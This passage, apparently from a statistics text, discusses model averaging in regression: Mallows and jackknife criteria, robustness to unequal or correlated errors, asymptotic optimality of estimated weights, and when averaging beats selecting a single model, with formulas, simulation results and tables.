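Fitting to one fewer observation matters little when cross-validation is used to estimate the forecast error at new values of the predictors. Hansen showed that, if the observations are an independent random sample, the expected value of the average squared delete-one residual is exactly the expected squared forecast error of a fit to n − 1 observations. The Mallows criterion instead estimates the error at the observed values of the predictors. In the earlier example with 50 predictors and 100 observations, the expected squared forecast error of a fit to all 100 observations is 2.02 if σ² = 1 and there is no bias. Cross-validation gives 2.04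 on average, and the Mallows criterion, divided by n, gives 1.50.

### When the two criteria nearly agree

If all leverages are small, 1/(1 − h) is about 1 + h. Write r_i for the ordinary residual of the average, y_i − μ̂_i(w). Ignoring terms in h²,

CV(w) ≈ Σ r_i² + 2 Σ_i r_i Σ_m w_m h_mi ê_mi.

If the fits are also close to the true mean, r_i and ê_mi are both close to ε_i. The second term is then about 2Σ ε_i² p_ii(w), where p_ii(w) = Σ w_m h_mi. With equal variances, its expected value is the Mallows penalty, 2σ² Σ w_m k_m. The two criteria should therefore choose similar weights when error variances are equal and every candidate model has few coefficients relative to the number of observations.

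The same approximation suggests how to make the Mallows criterion robust to unequal variances. In 2013, Liu and Okui proposed the criterion

‖y − P(w)y‖² + 2 Σ ê_i² p_ii(w),

where ê_i is the residual of the largest candidate, scaled up to allow for the coefficients it has estimated. The squared residual of a single observation is a very noisy estimate of its variance, but the sum averages out much of the noise. In the eight-month example, this penalty equals the ordinary Mallows penalty.

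*A Combination Method for Averaging OLS and GLS Estimators* (2019) compared this robust criterion with the standard one in simulations with 50 observations and ten nested candidates. The two performed similarly when the error variances were equal, but the robust criterion did better when the standard deviation of the errors was proportional to the size of one predictor. The candidates can instead be fitted by generalised least squares, which gives less weight to noisier observations. Averaging these fits did best when the variances differed strongly, provided the variances were estimated with a flexible nearest-neighbour method.

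### Hansen and Racine's simulations and wage data

Hansen and Racine simulated outcomes from a regression with an intercept and a very long list of independent, normally distributed predictors, whose coefficients shrank steadily down the list. The samples had 25, 50, 75 or 100 observations, with 9, 11, 13 or 14 nested candidate models respectively. The predictors explained between about 10 and 80 per cent of the outcome's variance. They compared JMA with Mallows averaging and with choosing one model by cross-validation, AIC or BIC, and averaged the squared error over 10,000 samples for each setting.

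With equal error variances, JMA had the lowest risk throughout, but its advantage over Mallows averaging was small and disappeared as the sample grew. In the second set of simulations, the standard deviation of each error was the square of the first predictor after the intercept. JMA again had the lowest risk in every setting, and its advantage over Mallows averaging was much larger, especially when the predictors explained little of the variation in the outcome.

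The shortfall in the Mallows penalty helps to explain this. In large samples, the coefficient on the predictor that drives the variance adds about 15 to a candidate's variance, and every other coefficient adds about 3. The Mallows penalty is the same for every coefficient. It is therefore about right for the candidate with only the intercept, but about a third of what it should be for the candidate with the intercept and this predictor. As a result, Mallows averaging gives too little weight to the intercept-only candidate, which is most useful when the predictors explain little. This design strongly favours JMA because the same variable determines both leverage and error variance. Hansen and Racine reported similar results for other patterns of unequal variance, but called the experiment modest.

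They also predicted the logarithm of hourly earnings for 526 American workers surveyed in 1976. They repeatedly split the data at random, fitted the models to one part and measured squared prediction error on the other. They used two lists of candidate models, one with 30 models of up to 30 coefficients and another with 11 models of up to 64 coefficients, including cubic terms and interactions. The table gives each method's median error over 1,000 splits divided by JMA's, so values above 1 favour JMA.

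| Workers used for fitting | Mallows averaging, 30 candidates | Cross-validated single model, 30 candidates | Mallows averaging, 11 candidates | Cross-validated single model, 11 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.01 | 1.07 | 4.46 | 0.98 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| 300 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| 400 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 1.01 |

Hansen and Racine suspected that the striking 4.46 was due to the variance estimate, which came from a model with 64 coefficients and only 100 workers. The Mallows criterion also understates the error of such a large model at new predictor values, which probably contributed. But JMA's advantage here is only over Mallows averaging. With the second list, choosing a single model by cross-validation did about as well as JMA at every sample size.

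### Correlated errors and time series

Delete-one predictions lose their main advantage when errors are correlated. If this month's error resembles last month's, a fit that omits this month's data still contains information about this month's error. The expected value of ε′P̃(w)ε then includes covariances between different errors, which the zeros on the diagonal of P̃(w) do not remove.

For a candidate with only an intercept, the delete-one prediction for each month is the average of the other months, including its neighbours. If errors in neighbouring months have a correlation of 0.4 and all others are uncorrelated, the expected value of ε′P̃ε is 0.8σ², so the cross-validation criterion is too low by 1.6σ² on average. The standard Mallows criterion is too low by almost the same amount. In forecasts several steps ahead, neighbouring errors share shocks, so forecasters can leave out the neighbours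 along with the observation itself.

Hansen and Racine's theory covers only random samples, although they expected the method to work for time series with unpredictable errors. Zhang, Wan and Zou (2013), in *Model averaging by jackknife criterion in models with dependent data*, extended the theory to correlated errors and to regressions that include lagged outcomes as predictors. The weights can be optimal in large samples even if the criterion is biased, as long as the bias is small relative to the risk, so their result does not rule out a harmful bias in a short series. Qu, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Prediction Intervals for Model Averaging*, established how fast the JMA weights converge in linear time-series models.

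Cheng, Ing and Yu, in *Toward optimal model averaging in regression models with time series errors*, instead corrected the Mallows criterion for the correlations. If Ω is the covariance matrix of the errors, multiplying the data by Ω^(−1/2) makes the errors uncorrelated with variance 1. Least squares on the transformed data is generalised least squares, and the criterion for averaging these fits is

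(y − μ̂(w))′Ω⁻¹(y − μ̂(w)) + 2 Σ w_m k_m.

In practice Ω is unknown, so Cheng and colleagues estimated its inverse from the residuals of a large least-squares model by relating each residual to a limited number of earlier ones. They argued that Zhang and colleagues' approach may be inefficient because it excludes candidates fitted by generalised least squares with an estimated covariance matrix. But Cheng and colleagues measured loss with the same Ω⁻¹ weighting as the criterion, so their theory does not show that the weights minimise ordinary squared prediction loss.

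### When there is no exact shortcut

The leverage formula is exact for least squares, but not for models that need an iterative fit, such as logistic regression. J-fold cross-validation is one way to avoid refitting each candidate n times. The forecaster divides the observations into J groups and predicts each group from a fit to all the others, so each candidate needs only J refits. *Model Averaging under Flexible Loss Functions* (2025) used this method to average models of quantiles as well as means. *High-Dimensional Model Averaging via Cross-Validation* (2025) combined it with a fast greedy algorithm for finding simplex weights.

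J-fold cross-validation saves computation but exaggerates the squared error, because each fit uses fewer observations. In the example with 50 predictors and 100 observations, five-fold cross-validation fits each model to 80 observations and gives an average squared error of 2.72. The correct value for the full sample is 2.02, and delete-one cross-validation gives 2.04. The exaggeration is greatest for models with many coefficients, so J-fold weights tend to favour small models. For linear regressions, the leverage shortcut avoids this problem and takes even less computation.

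Another approach is to approximate the delete-one fits. *Unified optimal model averaging with a general loss function based on cross-validation* (2024) used a second-order approximation that works for leaving out either a single observation or all observations on one subject. Chen, Liao and Xu (2026), in *An Efficient Jackknife Model Averaging Method*, developed an approximate criterion for generalised linear models, which include logistic regression. They proved that, under certain conditions, the difference between its weights and the exact delete-one weights vanishes as the sample grows. Their procedure can also screen out candidate models first, because a very long list takes time to fit and weight even without refits.

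## Do the estimated weights do as well as the best possible weights?

Both criteria estimate the error of weights fixed in advance, but forecasters use weights chosen from the data. The usual theoretical defence of this practice is asymptotic optimality, which means that the ratio of the chosen weights' error to that of the best weights in the same set tends to one as the sample grows.

### Loss optimality and risk optimality

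Let W be the set of allowed weights and ŵ the weights that minimise the criterion over W. The weights are asymptotically loss optimal if

L(ŵ) / min L(w) → 1,

where the minimum is over W. Since the loss is random, the convergence is in probability: the chance that the ratio exceeds 1 by any given amount goes to zero.

Risk optimality replaces the denominator with the oracle risk, min R(w). For the numerator, Xu and Zhang (2024), in *On Asymptotic Optimality of Least Squares Model Averaging*, used R(ŵ), the risk formula evaluated at the estimated weights as if they had been fixed in advance, while Peng used the expected loss E[L(ŵ)]. Loss optimality has the harder target because the weights with the smallest loss can adapt to the errors in the sample, unlike the oracle weights.

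Optimality is always relative to a weight set and a list of candidates. If W contains only the equal weights, they are trivially optimal. In the electricity example, the oracle risk is 4 over the simplex and 3.5 over the box. If that ratio held in larger problems, weights asymptotically optimal over the simplex would still have a risk one seventh higher than the best box weights. If every candidate omits temperature, optimality only means doing as well as the best average without temperature.

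### Why the smallest risk must grow

The proof compares the Mallows criterion with the loss. From the algebra Hansen used to show unbiasedness,

C(w) = L(w) + ‖ε‖² + D(w),

D(w) = 2ε′(I − P(w))μ − 2{ε′P(w)ε − σ² tr P(w)}.

The term ‖ε‖² is the same for all weights, so only D(w) can mislead the forecaster. Suppose that |D(w)| is at most δL(w) for every allowed w, with δ below 1, and let w_L be the weights with the smallest loss. Since ŵ minimises the criterion, L(ŵ) + D(ŵ) is no larger than L(w_L) + D(w_L). Therefore

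L(ŵ) ≤ L(w_L) · (1 + δ)/(1 − δ).

With δ = 0.05, the loss is at most 10.5 per cent above the smallest possible. If δ goes to zero, the weights are asymptotically loss optimal.

How large is D(w)? For fixed weights and normal errors, it has mean zero and variance

4σ²‖(I − P(w))μ‖² + 8σ⁴ tr{P(w)²} ≤ 8σ²R(w).

Its standard deviation is therefore at most 2.83σ√R(w). This bound is small relative to R(w) only if R(w) is much larger than σ². With equal weights in the electricity example, the standard deviation is 5.3 and the risk is 4. If the risk were 40,000, the standard deviation would be at most 1.4 per cent of it.

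This is why the theorems assume that the oracle risk ξ, summed over all n observations, grows without bound. The risk per observation can still go to zero, for example when ξ grows like √n.

The condition rules out a correct candidate of fixed size. A regression with six coefficients and no bias has a risk of 6σ² at every sample size, so ξ never exceeds 6σ² and D(w) stays large relative to the risk. Hansen noted that Mallows averaging is not asymptotically optimal in this case.

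The condition holds easily when every candidate in a fixed list omits something relevant, because the squared biases grow in proportion to n. But averaging then helps little. Fang, Yuan and Tian (2022) showed in *An Asymptotic Theory for Least Squares Model Averaging with Nested Models* that if all the nested candidates are too small, the weight on the largest tends to one. The ratio of losses can tend to one even though the forecasts remain badly biased.

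### From a grid of weights to the whole simplex

D(w) must be small at all allowed weight vectors simultaneously, and the simplex contains infinitely many. Hansen avoided this difficulty in 2007 by allowing only weights that are multiples of 1/N for a fixed N. He could then apply Li's 1987 theorem, which requires the sum of R(w)^−(N+1) over all allowed weight vectors to go to zero. With 20 candidates, there are 210 such vectors for N = 2 and about 20 million for N = 10. In a nested list, putting weight on larger candidates adds variance, so the terms of the sum shrink fast enough even if the list grows without limit. However, Hansen's proof requires the errors to have 4(N + 1) finite moments, so a finer grid needs a stronger assumption. For N = 10, the requirement is 44 moments, which excludes many heavy-tailed distributions.

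Wan and colleagues removed both the grid and the nesting. Hansen's lecture notes explain the main step of their proof. The first part of D(w) contains

ε′(I − P(w))μ = Σ w_m ε′(I − P_m)μ,

which for simplex weights is an average of M terms, one for each candidate. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so it is enough to control M terms instead of infinitely many. (For weights whose sum can be as large as M, the same argument gives a bound M times as large.) Adding up the probabilities that each term is large leads to a condition of the form

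M Σ R_m / ξ² → 0,

where R_m is the risk of candidate m alone.

This condition is demanding because the sum includes the worst candidates. If one candidate omits an important predictor, its risk grows in proportion to n, and ξ must then grow faster than √n, however short the list. Zhang (2020), in *A New Study on Asymptotic Optimality of Least Squares Model Averaging*, found a proof that does not restrict the risk of the worst candidate. His condition is

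M²/ξ → 0.

It is never stricter than the earlier one, because every R_m is at least ξ and so M Σ R_m/ξ² is at least M²/ξ.

Similar theorems exist for cross-validation. Hansen and Racine's version requires the leverages to vanish, ξ to grow without bound, and the error variances to stay within fixed positive limits. For J-fold weights, *High-Dimensional Model Averaging via Cross-Validation* proved a form of risk optimality that holds even when the number of predictors and the number of candidate models both exceed the sample size.

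### What the restrictions cost

Peng and colleagues asked whether these theorems compare the estimated weights with a target worth reaching. Suppose there are as many predictors as observations. The predictors are uncorrelated, each has a mean square of 1, and predictor j has coefficient 1/j. The nested candidates add one predictor at a time in this order, and σ² = 1. With n = 10,000, the smallest possible risks are as follows.

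| Allowed averages | Smallest risk |
|---|---|
| All 10,000 candidates, any simplex weights | 156 |
| All 10,000 candidates, weights of 0, ½ or 1 | 172 |
| One candidate chosen from all 10,000 | 199 |
| First 21 candidates, any simplex weights | 485 |

Restricting the weights to multiples of one half raises the oracle risk by 10 per cent, and this gap does not close as n grows. Peng and colleagues proved that any fixed grid of weights leaves such a gap when the coefficients decline at a polynomial rate, like 1/j.

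Limiting the number of candidates is worse. In this example, the conditions of Wan and colleagues and of Zhang both require that number to grow more slowly than n^(1/3), which is about 21 here. The best single candidate has 100 predictors, and its size grows like √n, so the conditions exclude it in large samples. Even the best average of the remaining candidates then has a much higher risk than the excluded candidate alone.

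Peng and colleagues also simulated 1,000 observations with 666 nested candidates, the same pattern of coefficients and a known error variance. They divided each restricted method's loss by the loss from Mallows averaging over all the candidates with any simplex weights. The average ratio was 1.09 when weights had to be multiples of one half and 1.06 when they had to be multiples of one fifth. It was 1.43 when the largest candidate allowed was half the size of the best single candidate, and 3.74 when it was roughly the square root of that size.

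The grid did better when the coefficients declined very fast, as exp(−j^1.25). Weights restricted to 0, 1/2 and 1 then had a loss about 10 per cent lower than unrestricted simplex weights. With such coefficients, the grid has almost the same oracle risk as the simplex in large samples, and choosing among fewer weights adds less to the loss.

For nested candidates and errors with tails no heavier than normal, Peng and colleagues proved that neither restriction is necessary. Apart from a term for estimating σ², their bound is

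E[L(ŵ)] ≤ ξ + C{σ²ψ + σ√(ψξ)},

where C does not depend on the sample size and ψ depends on the list of candidates and the pattern of coefficients. When the coefficients are 1/j and the list contains all the nested candidates, ψ grows no faster than (log n)³, while ξ grows like √n. The excess therefore becomes negligible relative to ξ, and Mallows averaging does as well as the best simplex average of all the nested candidates.

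The bound holds at every sample size but is loose at moderate ones. With n = 10,000, ψ is about 900 and ξ is only 156, so the bound guarantees little unless C is very small.

A shorter list of candidate models can have almost the same oracle risk. Peng and colleagues suggested starting with about log n predictors and adding more in groups, each larger than the last by a factor of about 1 + 1/log n. This reduces 10,000 candidates to 46. Peng later showed that, with such a list, four finite moments of the errors are enough for optimality, as long as ξ grows faster than (log n)⁴ and the variance estimate is good enough.

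His simulations used heavy-tailed errors and samples of 100 to 12,800 observations. When the coefficients declined at a polynomial rate, the ratio of average loss to oracle risk gradually fell towards 1. When they declined as exp(−√j), the ratio stayed well above 1 even in the largest samples, because the oracle risk then grows so slowly that the extra loss from estimating the weights remains noticeable relative to it.

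### Any list of candidates

Peng derived bounds for any list of candidates, nested or not, and at any sample size. They assume four finite moments and a sufficiently accurate variance estimate. If the average squared true mean is bounded, the expected loss exceeds the oracle risk by at most a constant times √(nM). Bellec's earlier result, for normal errors and a known variance, has √(n log M) in place of √(nM). Both bounds grow with √n even when the list is short.

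Peng's other bound has the form

E[L(ŵ)] ≤ (1 + o(1))ξ + CM²,

where o(1) is a quantity that vanishes as the sample grows. By letting the multiple of ξ be slightly above 1, he obtained an extra term that does not grow with n when the number of candidates is fixed. The table compares the three terms for 10,000 observations, with every constant set to 1.

| Candidates M | √(nM) | √(n log M) | M² |
|---|---|---|---|
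| 5 | 224 | 127 | 25 |
| 20 | 447 | 173 | 400 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 215 | 10,000 |

The table shows only how the terms grow, because the true constants are unknown. The M² bound is most useful for short lists, since it improves on the √(nM) bound only up to about n^(1/3) candidates. It implies risk optimality under Zhang's condition, M²/ξ → 0. The √(nM) bound comes from a more detailed inequality, which implies risk optimality if Σ R_m/ξ² → 0. Wan and colleagues used the same condition with an extra factor of M, but their result was for the loss.

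These bounds are of little use for a list of all subsets. With 20 predictors, M² is over a trillion. Peng proved that any estimator faces this difficulty, not just those based on the Mallows criterion. For uncorrelated predictors and normal errors, he compared an estimator's risk with 1 plus the oracle risk for all subsets (taking σ² = 1). For any estimator, the worst-case ratio is at least about 2 log p when the number of predictors p is large, which is about 14 for 1,000 predictors. Even if p is fixed at a large enough value, the worst-case ratio stays above 1 however many observations there are.

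The reason is that among p useless predictors, the largest estimated coefficient is typically about √(2 log p) standard errors from zero. A forecaster cannot reliably distinguish smaller true coefficients from noise, but the oracle weights depend on the true coefficients. Peng attained the 2 log p limit by using box weights on one-predictor candidates and a penalty 2 log p times the Mallows penalty.

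Peng and colleagues showed that if the forecaster can rank the predictors roughly by importance, nested Mallows averaging can match the best average of all subsets, provided the coefficients do not decline too fast. If any order is possible, no estimator can do so in general, even if the forecaster knows the size of every coefficient but not which predictor it belongs to. Ranking the predictors with the same data cannot solve this problem.

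### When one candidate is correct

The theorems that need ξ to grow do not cover a list containing a correct model of fixed size. Xu and Zhang studied a simple example with three uncorrelated predictors, of which the third is useless. The candidates use the first predictor, the first two, or all three, so the middle candidate is the smallest correct one. Its risk is 2σ², and the oracle risk is only slightly lower:

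ξ = 2σ² − σ⁴/(nβ² + σ²),

where β is the coefficient of the second predictor.

If the forecaster replaces the 2 in the Mallows penalty with log n, the weight on the correct candidate and the ratio R(ŵ)/ξ both tend to 1. These weights are asymptotically risk optimal, but Xu and Zhang proved that they are not loss optimal.

For example, suppose n = 100, σ² = 1 and β = 1. The standard error of the estimate of β is 0.1, so an estimate of 1.1 is quite likely. Moving a weight of 1/11 from the correct candidate to the smallest one would shrink this estimate to exactly 1 and reduce the loss by 100 × 0.1² = 1, which is half the correct candidate's expected loss of 2. But the forecaster does not know whether the estimate is too high or too low. In large samples, it is too high about half the time, and in those cases the smallest loss is on average half the correct candidate's loss. When the estimate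 is too low, the correct candidate is already the best choice in the simplex.

Fang and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion about loss optimality with the log n penalty. They used a weight set that excludes positive but very low total weight on the candidate models that are too small. Hansen's grid also excludes such weights. For example, it does not allow a weight of 1/11 when N = 10. The useful correction shrinks like 1/√n as n grows, so any fixed grid eventually excludes it. The same weights can therefore be loss optimal over the grid but not over the simplex, which contains better weights.

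The smallest possible loss is even harder to match when the weights are free. Free weights can raise or lower each estimated coefficient separately, so the smallest loss in this example is exactly zero, which no method based on the data can match. Risk is therefore a better measure for comparing weight sets.

With the ordinary Mallows penalty, neither form of optimality holds in this example. In large samples, the weight on the largest candidate behaves like

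max(1 − 1/Z², 0),

where Z is a standard normal variable. This is the earlier 1 − 1/F rule applied to a useless predictor. The weight is positive in 32 per cent of samples, however large n is. On average, R(ŵ) is about 4.5 per cent above the oracle risk, but the expected loss is about 17 per cent above it. The two differ because the useless predictor gets the most weight when its estimated coefficient happens to be far from zero. R(ŵ) ignores this dependence and so understates the cost of estimating the weights.

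Xu and Zhang also simulated a case with five relevant predictors and 11 nested candidates, six of them too large. With up to 50,000 observations, the ratio of R(ŵ) to the oracle risk settled near 1.08 for the Mallows penalty and approached 1 for the log n penalty. The loss ratio stayed above 2 for the Mallows penalty and above 1.5 for the log n penalty. In theory, both penalties can be optimal in both senses if the size of the correct model grows slowly with the sample size. For the Mallows penalty, their proof also assumes that the largest candidate is only slightly larger than the correct model.

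The heavier penalty can do much worse when no small candidate is correct. In the example with coefficients 1/j and 10,000 observations, log n is about 9.2. The weights that minimise the expected value of the criterion with this penalty have a risk of about 290, compared with 156 for the oracle weights and 199 for the best single candidate.

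## When does averaging beat choosing a single model?

With coefficients 1/j and 10,000 observations, the best simplex average had a risk of 156, compared with 199 for the best single candidate. Splitting the risk of nested candidates into one term for each group of predictors shows what causes the gap and when it disappears.

### Splitting the risk into blocks

Call the d_m predictors that candidate m adds to candidate m − 1 block m, and let

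D_m = P_m − P_(m−1), with P_0 = 0.

This matrix projects onto the part of block m that the earlier blocks cannot reproduce. Because P_mP_l is the hat matrix of the smaller candidate, the projections for different blocks are orthogonal: D_mD_l = 0. Since P_m = D_1 + … + D_m, the weight on a candidate counts towards every block it contains. Block m therefore gets the cumulative weight

γ_m = w_m + w_(m+1) + … + w_M,

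and P(w) = Σ γ_m D_m. Write a_m = ‖D_mμ‖² for the block's signal and s_m = σ²d_m for its estimation variance. Substituting into the risk formula, all the cross terms vanish and

R(w) = Σ [a_m(1 − γ_m)² + s_mγ_m²] + ‖(I − P_M)μ‖².

Shrinking block m's contribution by the factor γ_m loses some signal and removes some noise. The first term in the brackets is the lost signal, and the second is the noise that remains. The last term is the signal that no candidate captures. The formula holds for any fixed weights. For errors with covariance matrix Ω, Xu and Zhang used the same formula with s_m = tr(D_mΩ).

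In the electricity example, the first block has a signal of 6 and a variance of 2, and the second has a signal of 4 and a variance of 4. Equal weights give γ_1 = 1 and γ_2 = ½, so the risk is 2 + (1 + 1) = 4, as before.

Choosing candidate m sets γ_1, …, γ_m to 1 and the rest to 0. Simplex weights also set γ_1 to 1, but the later factors can decrease gradually from 1 to 0.

### The gain from one block

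Consider a single block with signal a and variance s. Selection either drops it, at a cost of a, or keeps it, at a cost of s, so the best choice costs min(a, s). Averaging can use any factor between 0 and 1. Setting the derivative of a(1 − γ)² + sγ² to zero gives

γ = a/(a + s), with risk as/(a + s).

The saving, as a share of the selection risk, is min(a, s)/(a + s).

| Signal-to-noise ratio a/s | Best selection risk (s = 1) | Best averaging risk (s = 1) | Saving |
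|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 33% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 33% |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 9% |

Averaging helps most when keeping and dropping the block are equally good. If the block is clearly useful or clearly useless, selection already gives a factor close to the best one.

### The most that averaging can save

If the signal-to-noise ratios decline along the list, the best single candidate keeps exactly the blocks with a_m > s_m. Compared with that candidate, averaging can reduce the error in each block by at most half, so it can reduce the total error by at most half. Xu and Zhang proved this bound for ordered blocks in large samples, and Cui and Yang proved it for nested candidates in any order and at every sample size.

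A short argument covers any order. Take some simplex weights and pick a single candidate at random, so that block m is in it with probability f(γ_m), where f(γ) is 2γ² for γ up to ½ and 1 − 2(1 − γ)² above that. This is possible because γ_m never rises along the list, so a single random cut-off for f(γ_m) always picks out one of the nested candidates. Block m then has an expected risk of

a_m(1 − f) + s_m f ≤ 2[a_m(1 − γ_m)² + s_mγ_m²],

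since f is never above 2γ² and 1 − f is never above 2(1 − γ)². The random candidate's expected risk is therefore at most twice that of the average, and at least one candidate must do as well as that.

Two candidates are enough to come close to the limit. Suppose σ² = 1, the first candidate has one coefficient, and the second adds 99 predictors with a total signal of 99. Either candidate alone has a risk of 100, and the best average has a risk of 50.5. In the electricity example, averaging reduces the risk by only a third, because the risk includes the first block's variance of 2 under both selection and averaging.

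### Slow and fast decay

With many blocks, the saving depends on how many have a ratio near 1. Peng and Yang (2022), in *On improvability of model selection by model averaging*, studied uncorrelated predictors that enter one at a time and found that averaging can significantly improve on the best single candidate under certain conditions. Xu and Zhang extended the analysis to blocks of several predictors, correlated predictors, and errors that are correlated or have unequal variances.

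The conditions concern how quickly the ratio a_m/s_m falls along the list. Decay is slow if, for some k > 1, moving from position m to position km multiplies the ratio by a factor that stays between two positive constants, both below 1/k. Coefficients j^−α with α > ½ satisfy this, since the factor is k^−2α. Decay is fast if the factor tends to zero for every k > 1, as it does for exponentially declining coefficients. Given enough candidates, averaging lowers the risk relative to selection by a fraction that stays bounded away from zero when decay is slow and tends to zero when it is fast.

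The next table extends the 1/j example to other sample sizes and to exponentially declining coefficients.

| Observations | Coefficients 1/j: best single, best average | Saving | Coefficients exp(−j/2): best single, best average | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18.5, 14.2 | 23% | 5.07, 4.15 | 18% |
| 10,000 | 199, 156 | 22% | 9.72, 8.71 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,999, 1,569 | 21% | 14.32, 13.32 | 7% |

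With coefficients 1/j, the best single candidate has about m* = √n predictors, and the ratio for predictor j is (m*/j)². This ratio is between ½ and 2 for predictors from about 0.71m* to 1.41m*. About 70 predictors are in this range with 10,000 observations, and their number grows in proportion to m*. With coefficients exp(−j/2), only one or two predictors are in this range at any sample size. Averaging then saves about 1 in total, while the selection risk grows like log n. Cui and Yang gave the same explanation for the difference between the two coefficient patterns.

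The large-sample saving for coefficients 1/j follows from replacing sums by integrals. The best single candidate has a variance of m* and a squared bias of about m*, so its risk is about 2m*. The average has a risk of about

Σ 1/(1 + (j/m*)²) ≈ m*π/2,

which is π/4, or 78.5 per cent, of the selection risk. For coefficients j^−α in general, the limiting ratio is

(2α − 1)π / (4α² sin(π/(2α))).

This is smallest at α = 1, so no polynomial pattern of this kind gives a limiting saving above 21.5 per cent. The bound of one half is correct but greatly overstates the possible saving in these cases.

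The distinction between slow and fast decay is also of little use for judging a particular sample. In simulations by Peng and colleagues with 1,000 observations, the best single candidate had about 75 predictors when the coefficients were j^−0.75 and about 77 when they were exp(−j^0.25). The second pattern counts as fast decay, but the averaging methods they compared performed similarly in both cases.

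### Short lists and other conditions

To improve much on the best single model, averaging needs candidates larger than that model. Xu and Zhang proved that if the number of candidates grows more slowly than the size of the best single model, the saving vanishes however the coefficients decay. Every block in such a list eventually has a ratio far above 1, and the signal outside the list accounts for most of the risk of both the best single candidate and the best average. With coefficients 1/j, 10,000 observations and only the first 21 candidates, the best single candidate has a risk of 485.0 and the best average has a risk of 484.7.

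For the same coefficients in large samples, averaging saves only 1.5 per cent if the list of models stops at half the size of the best single model, 11 per cent if it stops exactly at that model, and 20 per cent if it goes on to twice that size. About half the possible gain therefore comes from partly including predictors that selection would drop.

Xu and Zhang's results on decay also assume that the blocks are ordered by importance, that their sizes stay bounded, and that the risk of the single candidates first falls and then rises along the relevant blocks. The last assumption excludes a correct model of fixed size. The results also don't cover coefficients that shrink towards zero as the sample grows. If a coefficient shrinks like 1/√n, its ratio can stay near 1 in every sample, so averaging could keep an advantage even with a few predictors.

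### When the data choose the model and the weights

If the selection method and the averaging method are both asymptotically optimal, the comparison between the oracles also holds for the methods. When coefficients decline polynomially, Mallows averaging over all nested candidates is optimal, so in large samples it beats even the best single candidate, which no selection method can identify with certainty. As Peng and Yang pointed out, a selection method such as AIC can match the best single candidate and still fall short of the best possible performance.

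*Model Averaging Is Asymptotically Better Than Model Selection For Prediction* (Le and Clarke, 2022) gave conditions under which six kinds of average, including Mallows averaging, do at least as well in large samples as any of their components. Despite the title, this allows a tie, which occurs for nested averages when decay is fast.

In smaller samples, both methods do worse than their oracles, but by different amounts. Suppose there is one added predictor, with normal errors and σ² = 1. Cp keeps it in full if F exceeds 2, while Mallows averaging multiplies its contribution by 1 − 1/F, or by zero if F is below 1. If the predictor's signal equals its variance, the oracle risks are 1 for selection and 0.5 for averaging, and the expected losses with the data-driven rules are 1.20 and 0.86, so averaging keeps most of its advantage. If the signal is nine times the variance, the oracle risks are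 1 and 0.9, but the expected losses are 1.27 and 1.41. Cp then keeps the predictor in full in 94 per cent of samples, while Mallows averaging always shrinks its contribution a little. Data-driven averaging can therefore do worse than data-driven selection when the signal is strong, even though the averaging oracle never does worse than the selection oracle.

Xu and Zhang simulated samples of 50 to 4,000 observations, with coefficients that declined along the blocks either polynomially (m^−1, m^−1.5 and m^−2) or exponentially (exp(−m), exp(−1.5m) and exp(−2m)). They compared Mallows averaging with choosing a single model by AIC or delete-one cross-validation. The gap between averaging and selection persisted as the sample grew when the decline was polynomial, but became very small in large samples when it was exponential. They found the same pattern when they compared jackknife averaging with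 cross-validated selection under autocorrelated errors with unequal variances.

### A case where averaging did not help

Schomaker and Heumann (2018), in *When and when not to use optimal model averaging*, reported a simulation in which averaging gained nothing. They generated 500 observations and ten correlated predictors, of which the second, sixth and ninth affected the outcome. The true relationship also included the square of the second predictor and the product of the sixth and ninth. The mean squared prediction errors over 5,000 runs were:

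| Method | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| Regression on all ten predictors | 22.38 |
| Stepwise selection by AIC | 22.34 |
| Mallows averaging | 22.39 |

There was very little to gain because estimating the full regression's 11 coefficients added only about 0.5 to the prediction error, or 2 per cent of the total. Most of the prediction error, about 20, came from the new outcomes' own errors, and much of the rest came from the squared term and the product, which none of these regressions included.

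The order of the predictors also hurt Mallows averaging. Schomaker and Heumann nested the candidate models in numerical order, so γ_m could not rise from one predictor to the next. Mallows averaging could keep the ninth predictor only by also keeping the eight before it, including the six useless ones. Only the tenth could shrink on its own, which explains why the result is almost identical to the full regression.

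In another of their simulations, seven of the ten predictors mattered. The mean squared error in estimating μ was 1.261 for AIC selection, 1.213 for Mallows averaging and 1.214 for the full regression. Averaging and the full regression both beat selection by 4 per cent, so the full regression is a necessary comparison when candidates are few and the sample is large.

Schomaker and Heumann found a use for these averages. In the simulation with the squared term and the product, they also used cross-validation to weight a varied set of methods, including random forests, additive models and regressions with products of predictors. The prediction error fell to 21.47, and then to 21.12 when they added Mallows, jackknife and lasso averages to the set, some of them with squares or products of the predictors. (The lasso shrinks coefficients and sets some to zero.) The averages with squares received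 about two thirds of the total weight, so much of their value probably came from capturing the missing squared term.

### Candidates that are not nested

The limit of one half does not apply to non-nested candidates. Peng and Yang noted that if all the candidates have large biases that cancel in an average, averaging can beat selection by an arbitrarily large factor. Cui and Yang constructed an example with L groups of about r predictors each, in which each candidate uses one group. The groups are correlated so that each captures most of the same signal, but the noise in their fits is largely independent. The best single candidate's risk grows in proportion to r, while the best average's grows only in proportion to 1 + r/L. The ratio of the average's risk to the single candidate's therefore tends to zero as both L and r grow.

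They also developed a method that builds a non-nested list from the data. It tries adding, removing or replacing predictors in the current candidates, and accepts a new candidate if it lowers the error on separate validation data after all the simplex weights have adjusted. On 26 of 32 data sets, this method had a lower average test error than all six selection methods in the comparison. The table shows the median reduction in test error relative to the lasso and to least squares on the predictors the lasso selected.

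| Data sets | Reduction relative to the lasso | Reduction relative to least squares after the lasso |
|---|---|---|
| 20 with fewer predictors than observations | 0.5% | 3.8% |
| 12 with at least as many predictors as observations | 7.5% | 13.7% |

The gain is smaller against the lasso itself, which already shrinks coefficients as averaging does. These figures may also overstate the benefit of the weights, because Cui and Yang averaged their method's predictions over ten splits of the training data. This can reduce error by itself, and they did not do it for the selection methods.

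## Why are the weights usually made to sum to one?

The averages in the previous section all used simplex weights, although neither the Mallows criterion nor delete-one cross-validation requires them. Most of the arguments for making the weights sum to one come from two related problems, combining existing forecasts and estimating a single parameter.

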